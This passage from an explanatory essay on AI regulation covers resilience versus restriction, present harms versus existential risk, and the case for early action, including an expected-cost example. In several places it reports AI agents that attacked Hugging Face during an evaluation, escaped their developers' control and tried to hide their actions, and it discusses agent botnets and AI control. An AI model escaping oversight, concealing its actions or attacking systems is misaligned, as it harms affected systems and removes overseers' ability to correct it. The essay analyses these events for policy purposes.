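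They accept that a few months can be useful. Government testing before release, for instance, could give defenders time to prepare. But how much a delay helps depends on who has to use it. A large software company may fix the flaws in its products in that time, while the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as poorly defended may not even start.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

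Narayanan and Kapoor say extraordinary government interventions tend to have three features. Such interventions are precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred. They burden people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. They also bypass normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

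California's SB 1047 had the first two features but went through the legislature. The Trump administration's ban on access to Mythos in June 2026, a month after the essay appeared, seems to have had all three. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as SB 1047, and their argument does not cover laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

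The test does not cleanly separate restriction from resilience. A duty to screen DNA orders is also precautionary, and it burdens sellers who have attacked no one. But Narayanan and Kapoor treat the three features as matters of degree, so they can still defend screening as cheaper than restricting AI and less of an obstacle to legitimate work.

They support their caution with cases in which the US government tried to restrict a technology or managed without restricting it. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages. They imposed export controls, proposed a built-in way for the government to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

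In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that Congress eventually passed punished only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and left the information legal for everyone else.

The third case is the closest to AI. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download such tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government help with security might have reduced the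 damage.

These precedents show that governments can overreact to a new technology, and that defenders sometimes gain more from it than attackers do. They are weaker evidence about AI agents. A fuzzer reports a flaw that a person must then exploit, but agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*.

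### Dangers that developers do not foresee

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with about half of the thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI he has seen. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He adds that employment and wages were rising for radiologists, who once seemed easy to replace.

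Thompson is much more worried about safety. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings dangers that earlier ones did not prepare people for. He thinks AI is a special case because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about in advance. He therefore considers it abnormal enough to justify extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

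Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will misuse AI, but they think his remedy has more drawbacks and protects less than resilience, which they argue helps wherever the danger comes from. They also find his remedy vague, and ask whether supporters of such measures would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or stop researchers from moving between countries. Unless supporters say where they would stop, Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to seek more power with each advance in AI, and again with the next powerful technology.

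This answer is about remedies and mostly doesn't dispute Thompson's premise. In their 2025 guide, the two had already accepted that powerful technologies have effects nobody foresees. One of their examples was "AI psychosis", a harm to chatbot users that surprised most observers. They see such surprises as normal because cars and social media produced them too. Thompson, however, is worried about surprises in what the technology itself can do.

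Some forms of resilience would help with unknown abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, none of which require anyone to guess the danger in advance. DNA screening, by contrast, helps only against a threat that someone has already identified. Thompson's remedy has the same limitation, because officials can keep a dangerous model off the market only if they know it is dangerous. If even the developers do not know, the government would have to restrict models almost indiscriminately or find out more about them first.

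### How much resilience governments have built

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor called the government's record on resilience underwhelming. People on both sides of the debate supported transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the federal government had taken no concrete action on them. Some members of Congress had sent a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks. Companies had done more through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme built around Mythos, and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. Narayanan and Kapoor considered these efforts important but insufficient.

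They argue that the way American government works favors restrictions over resilience. Building resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a handful of AI companies. Restrictions are also more satisfying, since the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden.

Brianna Rosen, who directs a cyber policy programme at Oxford University, doubts that governments are ready for either approach. In Cybernews' *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype*, she says they lack technical staff and know too little about companies' unreleased models. She also thinks that comparisons with the Industrial Revolution create a false sense of security because AI is moving so fast. The staff shortage is especially serious for resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say requires more of government than restriction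 does.

In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that a national policy for screening orders of DNA and other genetic material was in place, a measure close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted. In December, according to *AI #197*, the US government and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. Neither the policy nor the appeal provides money for hospitals or small towns to replace their systems.

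### What the agent incidents changed

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other agents had escaped their developers' control, Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views, writing that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing AI. This concession is significant because the core of the thesis in their 2025 guide was that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so slow adoption could not have prevented it.

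They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking because they gave too little weight to how unevenly it progresses across skills. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI from the outside, without relying on its having the right goals, did not seem "particularly hard". They now say control is not a solved problem. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that these methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in them.

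They think the incidents support another part of their thesis, that danger will build up gradually, with warning signs. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm when their behavior became public, and the reaction was fierce. That is a fair reading of these cases, but the warning came partly because the agents hid their actions badly. Many AI safety researchers expect later agents to get better at hiding their reasoning.

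Narayanan and Kapoor now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they organise safety work. They also think it plausible that AI agents will shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers. In 2025 they argued that restricting AI tools for finding software flaws would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". They still prioritise defence over restriction, but by their own reasoning the case against restriction would weaken if attackers gained the advantage.

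## The case for dealing with present harms first

Some researchers think the debate over how much time governments have overlooks the people AI has already hurt. Among the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They want governments to deal with present harms first, and they regard warnings about existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) as a distraction that benefits AI companies.

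### The argument since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way (DAIR, 2023). They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, that synthetic media were spreading prejudice and making information less reliable, and that a few people were gaining too much power.

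Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The four wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance, to have a say. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to blame the machine for its makers' decisions.

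The journal Nature took a similar position that June in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a critical reply, reports that the journal ended the editorial by calling existential risk narratives "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks.

Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics in Hannover, renewed the argument in a January 2026 essay. His examples of present harm, as reported in Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says*, include low-paid workers who label training data, artists whose work companies copy without consent, and environmental damage from data centres. He would apply existing product liability and duty-of-care laws to AI. Casado also prefers existing law, but he sees it as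 a reason to hold off on new rules, while Osborne wants governments to use it against the companies.

People disagree about which harms are present. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks AI risks by the evidence for them. It places job losses and concentrated power among the observable risks, and a superintelligent AI with harmful goals among the speculative ones. But the evidence on jobs is mixed, and since the ranking appeared, AI agents have escaped their developers' control, though none was superintelligent.

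### The record of harm

Some of the largest figures for present harms come from intimate deepfakes. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

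The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear. The group did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok invented, and the number of victims is unknown. X restricted the feature in January, after regulators in several countries intervened. Researchers could measure this harm within weeks because Grok posted the images publicly, whereas evidence of fraud or private abuse is rarely public.

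Individual fraud cases can be very well documented. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, then transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters. A case like this shows that the method works against a large company, but not how often criminals use it. National fraud totals do not show how often either, because they include crimes that needed no AI.

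Wrongful arrests are fewer but easier to trace. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera. They held him for about 30 hours. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States, and there may be more, because police often do not disclose that they used the software. The officers share the blame, because in several cases they had not checked basic evidence such as an alibi.

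Williams's case supports the claim that some remedies are known. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition match alone. This rule doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and it would still be useful if the software became much more accurate.

Discrimination is harder to see in a single case, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) drew on the records of a large American hospital to study how its software chose patients for extra care. The software used a patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have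 raised the share of Black patients among those the software automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study clearly shows unequal access to care, but it does not count the people whose health suffered, and it does not cover the chatbots and agents that most of the current debate is about.

The chatbot cases involve the gravest harm, but its causes are the least certain. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging that the product had made him emotionally dependent and drawn him into sexualised conversations. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

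In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had pointed him towards help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Records of the conversations can show what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether he would have lived without it.

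OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes their condition better or worse, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and do not use chatbots over time.

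These harms are too different to combine into one total, but there is already enough evidence that most of them happen. Someone who demands documented harm before regulation therefore has much less reason to oppose rules on intimate deepfakes or face recognition than rules on future models.

### Does concern about one risk reduce concern about another?

The distraction argument combines two claims. The first is that present harms deserve priority, which is mostly a judgement about values and evidence. The second is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harm, and researchers can test this claim. Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the effects of automated systems, took long-term risks seriously in a September 2025 position paper but objected to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the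 sole focus. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Present harms have a good claim to priority because the victims exist and regulators can find out whether a remedy works. Price and Connelly reply that if the possible damage is much greater, a risk has to be much less likely before anyone can safely ignore it. They compare AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said their target was no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price and Connelly would want a technology that might threaten the whole species to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which they estimate has one serious accident per 10 million flights.

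Without claiming that AI is more dangerous than this, they object that Nature's editors could not have known it was safe enough to dismiss the warnings. This is a strong argument against ignoring catastrophic risk but a weaker one about priorities, because it gives a government with a limited budget no way to decide how much to spend on preventing an uncertain catastrophe and how much on helping people whom deepfakes have already harmed.

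Price and Connelly also think it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about both. An essay in The Wire answers that people can in theory, but in practice "money and attention are finite".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, dealt with its immediate effects on society, or presented its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about different risks, including bias, misinformation and job losses.

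Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two.

The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's more careful wording fits the evidence better. In a University of Zurich release, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Survey participants can call both risks serious without giving anything up, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on biological weapons has less time for face recognition. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage.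 To test whether interest in catastrophic risk distracts institutions, researchers would have to track budgets, hearings and staff time as that interest grew.

Talk of catastrophe may also be a poor way to win public support for action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. Greater concern may not lead to political action, but if the finding holds, campaigners who fear catastrophe may do better to talk about these harms too.

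### Money, news coverage and laws

Critics have better grounds for complaint about funders and the press than about the public. AlgorithmWatch cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. This shows that the field has a wealthy backer, but the money might not otherwise have gone to people fighting discrimination or online abuse, since the foundation also supports causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. Its grants could still favor catastrophic risk by paying for more experts, reports and meetings with officials on that subject than on present harms.

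In a May 2023 letter, 16 experts from several countries complained that the media relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain AI's harms. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) quotes them as saying that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined the coverage for too long. Bender made a similar complaint in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender objects that journalists treat people in the industry as authorities and put outside critics in a "sceptics box". Both complaints are about whom journalists believe, and neither the letter nor the essay shows that coverage of present harms fell.

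*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, makes this case about regulation. It argues that while governments set up taskforces on frontier AI, the laws that protect warehouse workers from algorithmic surveillance are becoming increasingly inadequate. Both may be true without one causing the other, since employers also oppose stronger labour laws for their own reasons.

The American record shows little sign of a direct trade-off between addressing present harms and addressing future ones. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed bills on risks that were already known. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

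President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and told agencies to address discrimination by automated systems. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. At least in this case, both sets of rules had the same political opponents. A few laws are too little evidence to rule out a trade-off in less visible work, such as which problems an agency's few technical staff investigate. But anyone who claims that concern about catastrophe has left victims with less protection should be able to name a measure that failed because of that concern.

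### Whether warnings help the companies

In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem*, Bender calls talk of doom "a large distraction and a sales technique" because it implies that the product is very powerful. Osborne thinks companies that present themselves as guardians against catastrophe get treated as national security actors instead of ordinary sellers of products, which weakens their liability. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses technology leaders of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law. She calls this "regulatory capture", a term for an industry's control over the rules meant to restrain it.

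In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks people who wanted to slow AI down have helped speed it up. He says their intentions were mostly good, but that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation.

Companies can gain from such warnings, but they also have a lot to lose. Concern about catastrophe led to SB 1047, which much of the industry fought. The warnings about Mythos led to a temporary ban on it, so if they were only advertising, they backfired badly on Anthropic. Some people who issue warnings have little to gain commercially. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about its dangers.

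A warning's profitability also does not determine whether it is true. Price and Connelly advise decision-makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless those motives bear on their credibility. Motives do bear on credibility when a company describes the abilities of its own unreleased model. The sensible response is to let outsiders check the claim, which requires the kind of disclosure that Gebru and Bender asked for in 2023.

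### Shared causes and shared remedies

People who work on present harms and those who work on catastrophic risk have often disliked each other. Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared AI ethics and AI safety to the feuding Judean liberation groups in a Monty Python film. Others have tried to bring the two camps together. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, wrote in June 2023 that both present harms and uncertain future risks needed urgent attention, citing a working group from several disciplines. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* lists Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind among the signatories of a joint statement on AI harms that Nelson had shared.

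In their August 2023 article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction, because many of the causes are the same. Developers do not fully understand how their models reach an answer, competition gives them a reason to release products early, and other people suffer much of the harm when something goes wrong. A hospital's biased software and a dangerous AI agent can both result from training a system on a measurable goal that differs from what people want.

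In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, which works mainly on catastrophic risk, supported legal liability for harm, closer scrutiny of general-purpose models throughout their development, and human oversight of automated decisions. The proposal for closer scrutiny came from the AI Now Institute, a research group known for its criticism of large technology companies. Osborne's demand for liability is similar to the first proposal.

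The overlap has limits, because some measures, such as securing models against theft or banning undressing software, address only one group's concerns. Some remedies also conflict. If a government restricts open-weight models to keep them from terrorists, it may give a few large companies more power, which is one of the present harms Gebru and Bender named. A legislature that wants to serve both groups can start with disclosure and liability, but it will still have to choose between the groups on questions like open-weight models.

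In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate. She describes a decisive catastrophe as a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, none of which threatens humanity by itself. Each harm weakens institutions and makes the next more damaging, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

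In her example, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights all grow worse together. People who no longer trust recordings or officials may ignore instructions in an emergency, for instance, and a government short of money may leave its power grid poorly defended. Price and Connelly similarly suggest that if addictive software is worsening a mental health crisis, it makes every other threat harder to deal with.

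If Kasirzadeh is right, protecting people from fraud or deepfakes also reduces existential risk, so the choice between addressing present and future harms is much less stark. But accumulative catastrophe is itself a projected harm, because only the individual harms have been documented, not their tendency to reinforce one another until society collapses. Societies also repair damage, as Britain did when it reduced road deaths. Her account depends on AI causing damage faster than institutions can repair it, so the relevant evidence is whether trust, public finances and essential services recover between shocks.

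## The case for acting before harm is documented

Governments could watch institutions weaken for years in the slow collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but other catastrophes might give far less warning. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors argued that society should prepare for the largest AI risks well before they appear. Governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, they wrote, and decades could be too long for AI.

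### Why waiting may be too late

The argument begins with harms too large to manage by trial and error. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can correct it and compensate its customers. Nobody can reverse a mass-casualty attack, and people might never regain control of an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world.

The case for acting early depends on how long defences take to build, as well as on how severe the harm could be. A government that could put a defence in place within days could wait for the first sign of trouble, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues think the defences will take years. Researchers do not yet know how to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and governments lack the staff and legal powers to supervise the companies that build them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 3% of publications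 on AI concerned safety, and they asked large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

The last step in the argument is that there may be no proof of a harm until the damage is done. All these conditions have to hold for the same harm, and for intimate deepfakes, for example, they did not. The argument therefore supports early action on particular dangers more than on AI in general, and someone can accept it for biological weapons but reject it for job losses.

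Much of what Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose is preparation. They want rules that take effect automatically if AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable future models, they want governments to be ready to license development, limit what the models may do on their own, or halt the work. One co-author, the computer scientist Dawn Song, also signed the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence. The two positions are compatible, because being ready to restrict a model commits a government to much less than restricting it does.

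### Amodei and Fukuyama

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought slowing down made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei (2026) now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

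Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which he says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. He accepts that it hurt nobody and cost little, but he worries about a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities. He thinks that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

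The botnet is Amodei's projection from a documented attack. He assumes that agents will gain abilities faster than developers correct their behavior, and that defenders will not catch up. But he gave a date, so by September 2027 outsiders may be able to judge whether any agents had reached that level of ability. If no attack comes, people will still disagree about whether precautions prevented it.

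Amodei doubts that legislatures can keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should therefore set standards voluntarily while laws are under way. Under his plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, then agree on limits to the pace of progress with government support, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed legislation including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

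Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and calls the unregulated race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. By Amodei's account, a coordinated slowdown would let leading developers keep their commercial advantage, which would suit a company in the lead. Karpf's objection is about who should set the pace, and it is not a reason to think that the present pace is safe.

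Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford with no AI company to protect, wrote in *Delegation and Destruction* that he had come to appreciate the dangers of AI as he learned more about what its future might look like. In a later column, *We Need an AI Regulator*, he writes that the dangers are "here and now", so he no longer thinks he is asking anyone to act before the danger has arrived. He argues that America can no longer simply let the technology develop unchecked, and that people should stop debating whether to have a regulator and work out how it should regulate. He also expects the dangers to change over time, which is a reason to prefer a regulator that can revise its rules over a law that lists today's threats.

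### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for preventing serious harm before there is full proof of it. Governments adopted a well-known weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work.

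Strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Wingspread Statement written by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists in 1998, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. Applied to AI, a weak version might support a duty to test models and report the results, while a strong one would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown it to be safe. No developer could fully meet that standard today because of the evaluation gap, so enforcing it literally would amount to a ban.

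The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considers weak versions sensible but almost too obvious to need stating. He argues that the strong version forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator that demands years of extra testing for a new drug protects some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. He thinks people find guidance in the strong version only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest.

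Amodei gives an example that counts against his own proposal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing AI by a year or two could lead to a great many deaths that cures would have prevented, and supporters of a slowdown have to weigh those deaths against the ones they hope to prevent.

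Sunstein thinks governments should sometimes act against catastrophes before they have proof. For the worst dangers, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, he proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle", under which regulators try to rule out the worst outcome while weighing the burdens and new risks their precautions create. He also thinks it is worth giving something up to avoid irreversible harm, since that keeps other choices open. The same reasoning favours precautions that are easy to undo, such as giving outside evaluators access.

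### The Collingridge dilemma

Besides risking catastrophe, waiting can make a technology harder to control, even one that looks harmless. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

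Bommasani and colleagues find this pattern in the history of the internet, where early technical choices persisted even as their risks emerged. Email is an example. Its designers were serving a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another, so they did not make it verify senders' identities. By the time fraudsters took advantage of this, so many people relied on email that engineers had to add checks on top of the old design, and forged messages remain a nuisance decades later.

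Firms and hospitals that reorganise their work around AI agents may become dependent in the same way. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that reorganisation takes decades, AI will remain fairly easy for governments to change for a long time. Open-weight models are an exception because nobody can recall them.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies and policies that are easy to correct, and to watch for signs of error. For AI laws, that could mean expiry dates, regular reviews and thresholds that an agency can change without new legislation. His advice helps less with irreversible harm, because correcting a rule later does not undo a catastrophe it failed to prevent.

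### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a government can act now or wait for one period, and that:

- p is the probability that a harm will occur if nobody acts
- L is the loss it would cause
- C is the cost of acting, now or later
- a is the share of the loss that acting now prevents
- q is the probability of a usable warning, if the harm is on its way
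- b is the share of the loss that acting after a warning prevents

If the government acts now, it pays C whether or not the harm comes, and still suffers part of the loss if it does. Its expected cost is C + p(1 − a)L. If it waits, it pays nothing unless the harm is coming. In that case it either misses the warning and suffers the full loss, or gets the warning, pays C and suffers the part of the loss that late action can't prevent. The expected cost of waiting is p[(1 − q)L + q(C + (1 − b)L)].

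Comparing the two, acting now is better when

p > C / (L(a − qb) + qC)

provided that the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, waiting is better at every value of p.

Suppose the harm would cost 100 times as much as the precaution (C = 1, L = 100), acting now would prevent half the loss, and the chance of a warning is 80%. If late action also prevents half the loss, the government should act now only if the probability of harm is above about 9.3%. If late action prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold falls to about 2.3%.

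For someone who puts the probability of harm at 5%, acting now has an expected loss of 3.5. Waiting has an expected loss of about 3.0 if late action works as well as early action, and about 4.6 if it prevents only a tenth of the harm. That person would therefore wait in the first case and act now in the second.

The table gives the threshold for other values, with C, L and a unchanged.

| Chance of a warning (q) | Late action prevents 10% | Late action prevents 50% | Late action prevents 70% |
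|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 9.3% | Waiting is always better |
| 100% | 2.4% | Waiting is always better | Waiting is always better |

When late action prevents only 10% of the loss, even a warning that is sure to come barely changes the threshold, because the government can do so little with it. When late action works as well as early action, the threshold depends almost entirely on how likely the warning is. In the last column, the government chooses a better measure because of what it learned while waiting, so if a warning is likely enough, waiting is the right choice no matter how probable the harm is.

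The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 9.3% to about 1%, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify acting on a tiny probability. Sunstein's objection has the opposite effect. If the precaution delays useful medicines and its true burden is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 36%.

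The example leaves out false alarms. These would make waiting less attractive, because the government would sometimes pay for late action it did not need. The example also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas a real government can take cheap measures now and keep expensive ones in reserve, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose.

### Which quantity each side disputes

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, disputes p. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he likens the chance that AI will wipe out humanity to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow, and he blames films and science fiction for the fear. But Kaplan is talking about extinction, while the world could recover from the damage Amodei's botnet would cause. Even if extinction is improbable, that tells us little about how likely the botnet is. People who seem to disagree about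 p often have different harms in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, calling it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Without a value for p, the example doesn't determine whether to act. But a government that waits is behaving as if p were below the threshold, even if it has never estimated p.

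| Position | Quantity in dispute | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | p | Extinction by AI is too unlikely to worry about |
| Lofgren and Newsom on SB 1047 | a and C | A law based on poor understanding prevents little and may do damage |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | q, b and C | Danger builds up with warning signs, society can adapt, and restrictions cost more than they seem to |
| Critics who put present harms first | C | Money and attention spent on future risks could have helped people whom AI has already hurt |
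| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | b | Protection takes years, so late action prevents little |
| Amodei | a | Extra time was of little use in 2023 and is valuable now |

Amodei's change of mind fits the example. If acting in 2023 would have prevented only 5% of the loss, waiting was better at every probability in both of the 80% cases above. A person could have opposed a pause in 2023 and support a slowdown now, while believing throughout that AI was very dangerous.

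Most of these disputes are about facts that research could help settle, such as how long a safeguard takes to build. The dispute about present harms is partly moral, because C depends on how much weight a government gives to people it could help today.

### Why the existing evidence may be biased

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the evidence available on AI is a skewed sample, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks.

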